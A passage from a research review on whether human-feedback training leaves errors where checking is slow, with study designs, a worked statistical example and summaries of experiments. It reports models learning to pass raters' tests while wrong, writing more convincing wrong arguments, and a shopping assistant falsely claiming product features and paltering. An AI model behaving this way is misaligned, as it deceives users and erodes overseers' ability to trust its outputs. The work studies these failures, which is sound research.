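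This problem can be large even when a computer does the checking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs and rewarded every program that passed a task's original tests, about three per task. The gold labels came from roughly a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang audited all 2,821 of the main model's rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 48% were verifiably wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or used inputs that the task didn't allow. The confirmed share was 69% under the first audit rules and fell as Zhang refined them, so researchers should publish their labelling rules before they see any results.

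Gold labels are also expensive. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review one answer containing code. At that rate, a thousand answers would take over 800 hours. Researchers can save money by labelling a random sample, but not by labelling only the claims that raters flagged, because all the missed errors are among the unflagged claims.

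How to draw the sample depends on its purpose. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, then simulated audits of them. The model was right on 80.5% of questions. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each group got labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 when every group got the same number. For comparing claims that take little time and effort to check with claims that take a lot, though, equal numbers are more sensible, and researchers can weight the results afterwards to describe the model's normal output.

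Finally, a third group of people would judge the claims under a time budget. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, they shouldn't know which version wrote an answer, and nobody should see the same question twice. They also shouldn't be the people who measured checking time and effort. Someone who finds a claim confusing may be both slow to check it and wrong about it, so time would seem to predict other people's errors when it only reflects that person's confusion.

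It would help to assign raters a time limit at random, say one minute or ten. If they miss errors in claims that take more time and effort to check because they run out of time, they should miss far fewer with ten minutes. If the longer limit makes no difference, the misses probably have another cause that is more common in these claims, such as errors that people don't recognise when they see them.

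### Two probabilities and a model for each

The probability of a missed error is the probability that a claim is wrong multiplied by the probability that raters accept it if it is wrong. A count of missed errors doesn't separate the two. A model's causal claims may contain many missed errors because the model often gets causes wrong, even if raters catch most of those mistakes.

Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, can describe each probability separately:

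log-odds(wrong) = a₀ + a₁C + a₂T + a₃CT

log-odds(accepted, if wrong) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂T + b₃CT

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). C is the base-10 logarithm of the checking time in minutes, so it is 0 for a claim that takes one minute to check and 1 for a claim that takes ten. T is 0 before feedback training and 1 after it. The researchers would fit the equation for wrongness to all the claims and the equation for acceptance only to the wrong ones.

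In the equation for wrongness, a₀ is the log-odds that a one-minute claim is wrong before training, and a₁ is how much higher the log-odds are for a ten-minute claim. Training changes the log-odds by a₂ for one-minute claims and by a₂ + a₃ for ten-minute claims, so a₃ is the difference between the two effects. If the second link of the argument is right and training mainly removes errors that are quick to check, a₃ is positive.

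The b coefficients have the same meanings for acceptance. A positive b₁ supports the first link, because it means hurried raters accept more of the wrong claims when checking takes longer. A positive b₂ + b₃ means raters became more likely to miss errors in ten-minute claims after training. A positive b₃ alone doesn't show this, since it could also come from errors in quick-to-check claims becoming easier to catch.

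### A worked example

Suppose each version of the model makes 1,000 cheap claims, which take one minute to check, and 1,000 costly claims, which take ten. Here are invented results with two possible outcomes for the costly claims after training:

| Claims | Wrong | Missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, before training | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Costly, before training | 200 | 120 | 60% |
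| Cheap, after training | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Costly, after training (outcome A) | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Costly, after training (outcome B) | 180 | 144 | 80% |

Before training, hard-to-check claims contain 120 of the 130 missed errors, or 92%. Under outcome A, they contain 108 of 112, or 96%. The share rises because training removed 60% of the errors in easy-to-check claims but only 10% of those in hard-to-check claims, not because any error became more convincing. The false positive rate for all claims also rises, from 43% to 51%, because a larger share of the remaining errors is in hard-to-check claims.

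Under outcome B, hard-to-check claims contain 97% of the missed errors, almost the same share as under outcome A. But the false positive rate on hard-to-check claims has risen from 60% to 80%, so only outcome B shows the model's outputs becoming more misleading. Training couldn't have produced this rise just by removing the errors that raters notice. If all 20 of the hard-to-check errors that disappeared had been errors that raters used to catch, raters would miss 120 of the remaining 180, or 67%, instead of the 144 they actually miss.

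The equation for wrongness is the same under both outcomes, with a₁ = 0.81, a₂ = −0.98 and a₃ = 0.85. In the equation for acceptance, b₁ is 2.60 and b₂ is 0. The outcomes differ only in b₃, which is 0 under A and 0.98 under B. A value of 0.98 means the odds of accepting a wrong claim that is hard to check rose by a factor of 2.7.

Four thousand claims are too few to estimate b₃ precisely. Under outcome B, its 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 2.29, mainly because raters missed only four errors in easy-to-check claims after training. The study could show that errors in hard-to-check claims became more misleading (the interval for these alone is 0.52 to 1.44), but not that they did so more than errors in easy-to-check claims. With four times as many easy-to-check claims, the interval for b₃ would be about 0.2 to 1.7.

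These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat every claim as independent. Claims from one answer share a source, a topic and often a mistake. In Zhang's audit, treating the 2,821 programs as independent would give an interval of about 46% to 49% for the share that were really wrong. Zhang resampled whole tasks instead and got 36% to 61%. Training also involves chance, so Zhang trained each version five times with different random seeds and used the training run as the unit of comparison. A study that trains one model only once can't separate the effect of feedback from chance.

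### Confounds and their controls

Claims that take more time and effort to check may also be harder for a model to get right, since scattered evidence makes both checking and answering harder. This raises a₁, and it would lead to more missed errors among these claims even if raters were equally good at catching every kind of error. The equation for acceptance mostly avoids this problem because it includes only wrong claims, but difficulty could still affect it if hard questions lead to subtler mistakes.

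Research on AI checkers suggests that the two kinds of difficulty are at least partly separate. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Checkers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but their success at catching wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. That success depended much more on which model had made the mistake. One checker rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers to maths problems but only 17% of a stronger model's.

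*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard maths problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share of steps they had got right. If they had simply accepted every step, the two shares would have been equal, so the models were doing some checking of work they had struggled to produce.

To control for difficulty, researchers can ask the original model each question many times, record how often it is right, and add this rate to both equations. They can also compare acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. This keeps the questions the same, but it can't show which errors training removes because it leaves them out.

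Training may also change how hard claims are to check, as it did for Kirchner and colleagues' maths solutions. One remedy is to time checkers twice, once with only the bare claim and once with the claim inside the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues similarly compared raters' verdicts on an answer alone with their verdicts on the answer and its justification. The time needed to check the bare claim can't depend on how well the model writes. If checking the claim inside the answer starts to take longer while the time for the bare claim stays the same, the writing is responsible.

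The main equations should use the checking cost measured before training. Training can get errors past a rater by making answers slower to check, and using the cost measured after training would hide that part of its effect. Refitting the equations with the post-training cost would then show how much of b₂ and b₃ the slowdown explains.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that human feedback caused a change, since any further training might have caused the same change. The control is a third model, trained from the same starting point on the same prompts but rewarded according to gold labels. Wen and colleagues trained such models and had people judge 160 of their 250 questions again. The false positive rate rose much less than it did after training on flawed rewards.

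However, this control isn't neutral. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, and its solutions were hard to follow. Wen and colleagues' reward for question answering didn't depend on the quality of the explanations, which were often unconvincing. If rewarding correctness alone makes explanations less convincing, the comparison will overstate how much human feedback makes errors harder to catch. Rewarding the third model for correct explanations as well would be better, though labelling those takes more work.

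Researchers can also test whether training introduced a misleading error or the model already made it. Zhang took the tasks where wrong programs kept passing the weak tests and being rewarded, and sampled programs for them from the untrained models. On 9 of 11 such tasks, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after, among programs that passed the weak tests. Training seemed to select mistakes the models already made rather than teach new ones, at least for small models over 400 training steps. The same comparison would work for claims, with hurried raters in place of the weak tests.

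Seeded errors are convenient because researchers know where they are, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that software easily detects errors made by swapping in the answer to another question, while a model's real errors stay plausible. But seeded errors can also be harder to find, as people had more trouble spotting bugs that McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert than natural bugs from the records of ChatGPT's raters. The contractors had tried to make their bugs subtle, and the natural ones were known only because a rater had already caught them.

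The main results should therefore rest on natural errors from a random sample in which every claim gets a gold label, whether or not anyone flagged it. Seeded errors are still useful for measuring the time and effort of checking. To validate them, the researchers can take questions where the model also made a natural error and compare how long people take to find each kind. Raters working under the time budget should see few or no seeded errors, because a higher error rate could make them more suspicious than usual.

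### Comparing cost with simpler predictors

A large b₁ wouldn't prove that measuring checking time is worthwhile, because something easier to record might predict missed errors just as well. For example, longer claims may take longer to check, and counting words is easier than timing a check. The fair test is to fit both equations with only the simple predictors (length, topic and the model's confidence), then add checking cost and see whether the predictions improve.

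The researchers should fit the equations to answers from before training and use them to predict missed errors after training, on prompts set aside at the start. Setting aside single claims isn't enough, since other claims from the same answer would reveal much of the result. For each claim, the predicted risk is the product of the two probabilities. A standard score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averaged over all claims. Lower scores are better. A claim with a predicted risk of 10% adds 2.3 to the total if raters miss an error in it and 0.1 if they don't.

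A more practical measure is how many missed errors an auditor would find. Under outcome B, the trained model's 2,000 claims contain 148 missed errors, so an auditor who rechecks 200 random claims can expect to find about 15. Rechecking 200 slow-to-check claims would turn up about 29. If the 200 claims with the longest text also contained 29, timing the checks would not have helped the auditor find more errors.

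Model confidence is probably the strongest simple predictor of whether a claim is wrong. Choi and colleagues found that models are usually right more often when they report higher confidence, though many are far too confident. But Zhu and colleagues got little benefit from rewriting only a model's least confident answers to sound unsure. Rewriting all of them usually helped raters at least as much, so confidence was a weak guide to which answers needed a warning. Confidence could also have opposite effects in the equations for wrongness and acceptance if a confident model is wrong less often but writes more persuasively when it is wrong. Researchers should therefore report how well each predictor does in each equation.

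The hardest predictor to beat is a small trial of the hurried check itself. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and, among those that passed the weak tests, recorded the share that failed the extra tests. This share predicted the tasks on which training would reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. For claims, a few raters could similarly judge the original model's answers under the time budget, and their verdicts could be compared with gold labels. This measures the false positive rate directly, so checking cost is unlikely to predict missed errors better. Checking cost would still be worth measuring if it predicted almost as well with far fewer gold labels, or if it worked for kinds of claim that the trial had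 not covered.

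## Whether feedback training leaves errors where checking is costly

The second step of the argument is that feedback training removes the errors raters notice and leaves the others. The best-known evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who had raters check outputs from before and after training under the same time limits. The raters missed far more errors in the outputs from after training, but other researchers have since found faults in the training that could explain some of the increase.

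### Timed raters before and after training

On the reading task, a version of the language model Llama 2 answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. Wen and colleagues cut the options for each question to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked one and argued for it, and a rater had three minutes with the story and the argument to decide which option was right. On the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder wrote Python programs for puzzles from the APPS collection. Raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their choice.

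The raters had a financial incentive to judge correctly. The 35 readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues had also screened 45 readers and 20 programmers on ten items each, and dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

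Three stand-ins for human raters supplied the rewards during training. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The third stand-in was a reward for programs that passed two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
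|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

(The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The shares of wrong verdicts cover all questions.)

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, yet raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. With the first reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time. Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes than before, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result.

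Raters didn't put in less effort either. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes before and after training. On programs, their average time rose from 540 seconds before training to 558 after, and they wrote slightly more tests. But because of the ten-minute limit, this average could not have risen by more than a minute, however much harder the programs became to check.

The false positive rates are more informative, since raters caught fewer errors in about the same time. If the exponential detection curve holds, the mean time to find an error roughly doubled on the reading task, from 3.4 to 7.0 minutes with the first reward model and from 3.9 to 8.5 with the second. For programs, it rose from 7.4 to 12.6 minutes. But the same rates could also mean that more of the errors were ones raters would never have recognised.

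### Errors that two simple tests cannot reach

The programming task shows most clearly how training can leave some errors in place. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how raters worked in a pilot study. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle, meaning the two that most of the untrained model's programs passed.

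This reward imitated the raters well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between raters and the full test suite. It also did not penalize an error that only a third test would expose. For example, a sorting program that fails on lists of more than a thousand numbers would pass two tests on short lists and get the same reward as a correct program.

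*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on this problem in training with automated checks, proves that even a complete record of which outputs earned a reward isn't enough to identify the wrong ones. No method that adjusts training using this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors while keeping the correct answers. For that guarantee, developers need other information, such as gold labels.

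Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed any of the rater's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

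The false positive rate can rise like this without any single error becoming harder to catch. Suppose raters accept 70% of wrong programs that pass simple tests and 12% of those that fail one. If 30% of the wrong programs pass, raters accept 29% of all wrong programs. If training raises the share that pass to 62%, raters accept 48%. These invented figures nearly reproduce the observed change. In Zhang's experiment with small models, training mostly selected mistakes the models already made, which makes this explanation more plausible.

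These results support the second link for programs, but the researchers designed the reward to be only as thorough as a hurried check. The experiment tested whether real raters would miss the errors that the reward didn't penalize, and they did.

### Programs that are harder to read

Training also seems to have made wrong programs take longer to check. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more possible paths from start to finish. Raters who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their tests, which the trained model's programs were good at passing.

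The reward may not have caused the change in style. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it limited each program to 384 tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. If programs over the limit earn no reward, training encourages dense code. The software also cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions, so the model sometimes had to solve a puzzle from an incomplete description.

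Other training methods can make checking slower for reasons unrelated to human raters. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a finding that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Longer wrong answers will often take longer to check. Rewarding readable code might help, but the review found no well-documented study that trained a model this way and then measured readability independently.

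### The dispute over the reading task

The faults that Chandna and colleagues found in the reading task are more serious. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument.

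Under these conditions, the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could recognise it only by how the argument sounded. The models that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The second link assumes that a model can respond to criticism by getting things right, but a model that can't do this can increase its reward only by arguing more convincingly.

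Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they used the new model but kept the old cuts to the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on other parts of the setup.

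The original team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because raters who are short of time can't read long sources either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a rater with three minutes has to judge much of an argument by how it sounds. But a rater can still search the story for a name or a quotation, which a reward model without the story can't do. Chandna and colleagues point out that the human judges in the work that inspired this design had several other sources of information. The original team also didn't explain in their reply why the model writing the answers should be unable to read the story.

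The new run covered only one of the three combinations of task and reward, and no people judged the outputs. It therefore shows that a model can become more accurate under this kind of training, but not whether its remaining errors are easier or harder to catch. Suppose the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For every 100 answers, raters would have missed 24 of 51 errors before training and 20 of 28 afterwards, so the model would make fewer errors but raters would miss a larger share of them.

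Flawed rewards seem to matter, since accuracy improved in the control runs where Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead. If those runs used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something from them, perhaps because the wording of the options gives some answers away. The reading results are still weak evidence about ordinary feedback training, where the model can normally see the source it has to answer from. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment can't show how often that happens in practice.

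### Whether training helps less with the hard errors

The false positive rates for whole answers don't show which errors survive. For that, researchers have to sort errors by how hard they are to catch. Zhu and colleagues did this with their comparison of verdicts with and without the model's justification, which gives four groups:

- wrong answers that raters accept without the justification
- wrong answers that they reject without it
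- right answers that they reject without it
- right answers that they accept without it

Each group's score is the share of its answers that raters judge correctly after seeing the justification. The overall measure, balanced verifiability, is the average of the four scores. A rater who accepts everything scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, at successive stages of training. The models first learned to imitate good answers, then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The researchers tested each model on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions.

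Raters' ability to catch wrong answers fell most for Tulu on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When raters saw Tulu's justifications, the share they caught of the wrong answers they had previously accepted fell from 71.7% before preference training to 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every justification more fluent, which removes cues that something is wrong.

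The averages over both models and all four sets of questions show a different pattern:

| Group | After imitation | After preference training | Final released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted without justification | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| Wrong, rejected without justification | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| Right, rejected without justification | 51% | 62% | 62% |
| Right, accepted without justification | 88% | 89% | 90% |

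After preference training, raters caught about four percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, both among those that were hard to judge and among those that were easy. The drop was no larger for the hard ones, and by the final release it remained only for the easy ones. Raters also accepted many more of the right answers they had first rejected. They seem to have become more willing to accept answers in general. Balanced verifiability rose in six of the eight combinations of model and questions.

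This is weak evidence against the idea that training makes errors harder to catch mainly where checking is already difficult, partly because the raters were language models. In a test with 19 students, the models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (Cohen's kappa was about 0.5). Zhu and colleagues recorded no checking times, so an answer that is hard to judge unaided might be quick to check with a calculator. They also regrouped the answers at each stage, so if training moved many wrong answers from the easy group to the hard one, the scores within each group would not show it.

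Two studies led by Jianhong Pang (not the Pang who led the work on QuALITY) sort errors by how people handle them. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed each AI-written image description to five people and gave them 15 seconds to find the false word. They called an error obvious if at least four people found it, and elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the median time was over 12 seconds.

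Time therefore mattered only in the borderline cases, and it could have been misleading on its own. One false claim was that a boat was made of wood. Only 20% of people caught this error, but the median response took 2.3 seconds because many accepted the claim almost at once.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, used the same rules with a 20-second limit to build a larger set of questions about images. They then trained three models that read both images and text, rewarding them for correct answers. Errors fell by these shares:

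| Model | Questions with obvious errors | Questions with elusive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49% | 34% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 58% | 36% |

This pattern would give a positive a₃ for all three models (0.44, 0.04 and 0.30) in the previous section's logistic model of wrong answers, although 0.04 is close to zero.

The second link predicts this pattern for feedback training, but here the reward depended on correctness, not a rater's approval. A more likely explanation is that details people overlook, such as the material of a boat, are also hard for models to detect. The same confound could arise with a model trained on human ratings.

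The same team also tested whether people could catch the errors that remained. LLaVA-OneVision described the same images before and after training, with a prompt telling it to make bold guesses about unclear details. The researchers picked 100 false sentences from each version, and ten people judged them without knowing which version had written them. Detection fell from 70% to 60%, and the average time rose from 12.39 to 13.15 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues had seen a similar effect with maths solutions when they rewarded a model only for being right.

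Ten raters are too few for a precise estimate. If all ten judged every sentence, the margin of error on the ten-point fall is between 4 points (if their verdicts were independent) and 13 points (if they always agreed). The prompt also encouraged guesses that a model would not normally make, so the rates may not apply to ordinary descriptions.

Pang, Ye and colleagues then changed the reward to target elusive errors. A correct answer still earned 1 point, but a wrong one lost μ(1 − a) points, where a is the share of people who had judged that item correctly and μ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty was 0.8μ for a mistake that one person in five caught and zero for one that everyone caught. During training, the software raised μ whenever the total of these penalties exceeded a set limit.

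The models answered 6 to 10 percentage points more of the elusive questions correctly with this reward than with the ordinary one. People caught 77% of the false sentences in LLaVA-OneVision's new descriptions, taking 11.84 seconds on average, compared with 60% after ordinary training. A measure of checkability taken before training can help developers influence which errors remain. But this measure was mostly people's accuracy under a time limit, and the experiment doesn't show that checking time alone would have worked as well.

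Obvious and elusive errors are not fully separate inside a model. In the earlier study, Pang, Cheng and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to obvious errors and suppressed it in the smallest of the three models. The rate of obvious errors fell by 32%, and the rate of elusive errors fell by 25%. Training that targets only the errors raters notice may therefore also reduce some of the errors they miss, which would weaken the second link.

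### Claims that users cannot check at all

People cannot check some claims when they give feedback. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant whose users could see only a product's price and had to ask about everything else. They compared a version of Llama 3 before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. They varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, showed that the product lacked the feature, or left the question open.

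Before training, the assistant said that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it did not, and in 20.9% of cases where the information was missing. After training, these shares rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The model's own estimates of what was true changed much less than its statements did, so ignorance doesn't explain the rise in these errors.

The experiment did not include claims that users could check, such as the price, so it can't show that false claims increased more where checking was impossible. Still, it would be surprising if the assistant had started to misstate a price shown on the user's screen. The experiment also relied on another model to classify the assistant's statements, though the categories (has the feature, lacks it or uncertain) leave little room for judgment.

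Liang and colleagues found that training also increased paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. An assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. A rater who checks the returns will confirm them and may stop there. Timing the check of each claim separately makes paltering look quick to check, because the user is misled by what the answer omits. People also disagreed about what counts as paltering or similar forms of evasion when Liang and colleagues asked them to label such statements (Krippendorff's α between 0.03 and 0.18).

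*RLHS* (2025), the paper that introduced the trained shopping assistant, proposes collecting feedback after people have seen a simulation of what happens next. A user who learns from the simulation that the new television lacks the promised feature can rate the advice accordingly. The simulation makes a claim that was impossible to check during the conversation easy to check before the user rates it.

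### How the studies bear on the three links

The direct test is still missing from the 2025 and 2026 studies. Pang, Ye and colleagues came close, but they rewarded correctness instead of human approval. The evidence for the second link is strongest where the reward could not reflect an error at all, as with programs that pass two simple tests and product features that users can't see. It is much weaker for errors that raters could have caught with more time, which is where a measure of checking time and effort would be most useful.

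| Study | Link 1: raters miss more errors in costly claims | Link 2: training leaves the errors raters miss | Link 3: cost predicts where missed errors lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Not tested, because the limit was the same for every item in a task | Supported for programs, disputed for reading | Not tested |
| Chandna and colleagues | Not tested | Weakens the evidence from reading | Not tested |
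| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | Not tested | Supported in theory | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not tested, because they recorded no times | Mixed, with losses on both easy and hard errors | Weak evidence against, using difficulty instead of cost |
| Pang, Ye and colleagues | Not tested, because detection rates defined the groups | Same pattern, but without human approval | Partial support, using mostly accuracy instead of time |
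| Liang and colleagues | Not tested | Supported for claims that users can't check | Not tested, because there were no checkable claims to compare |
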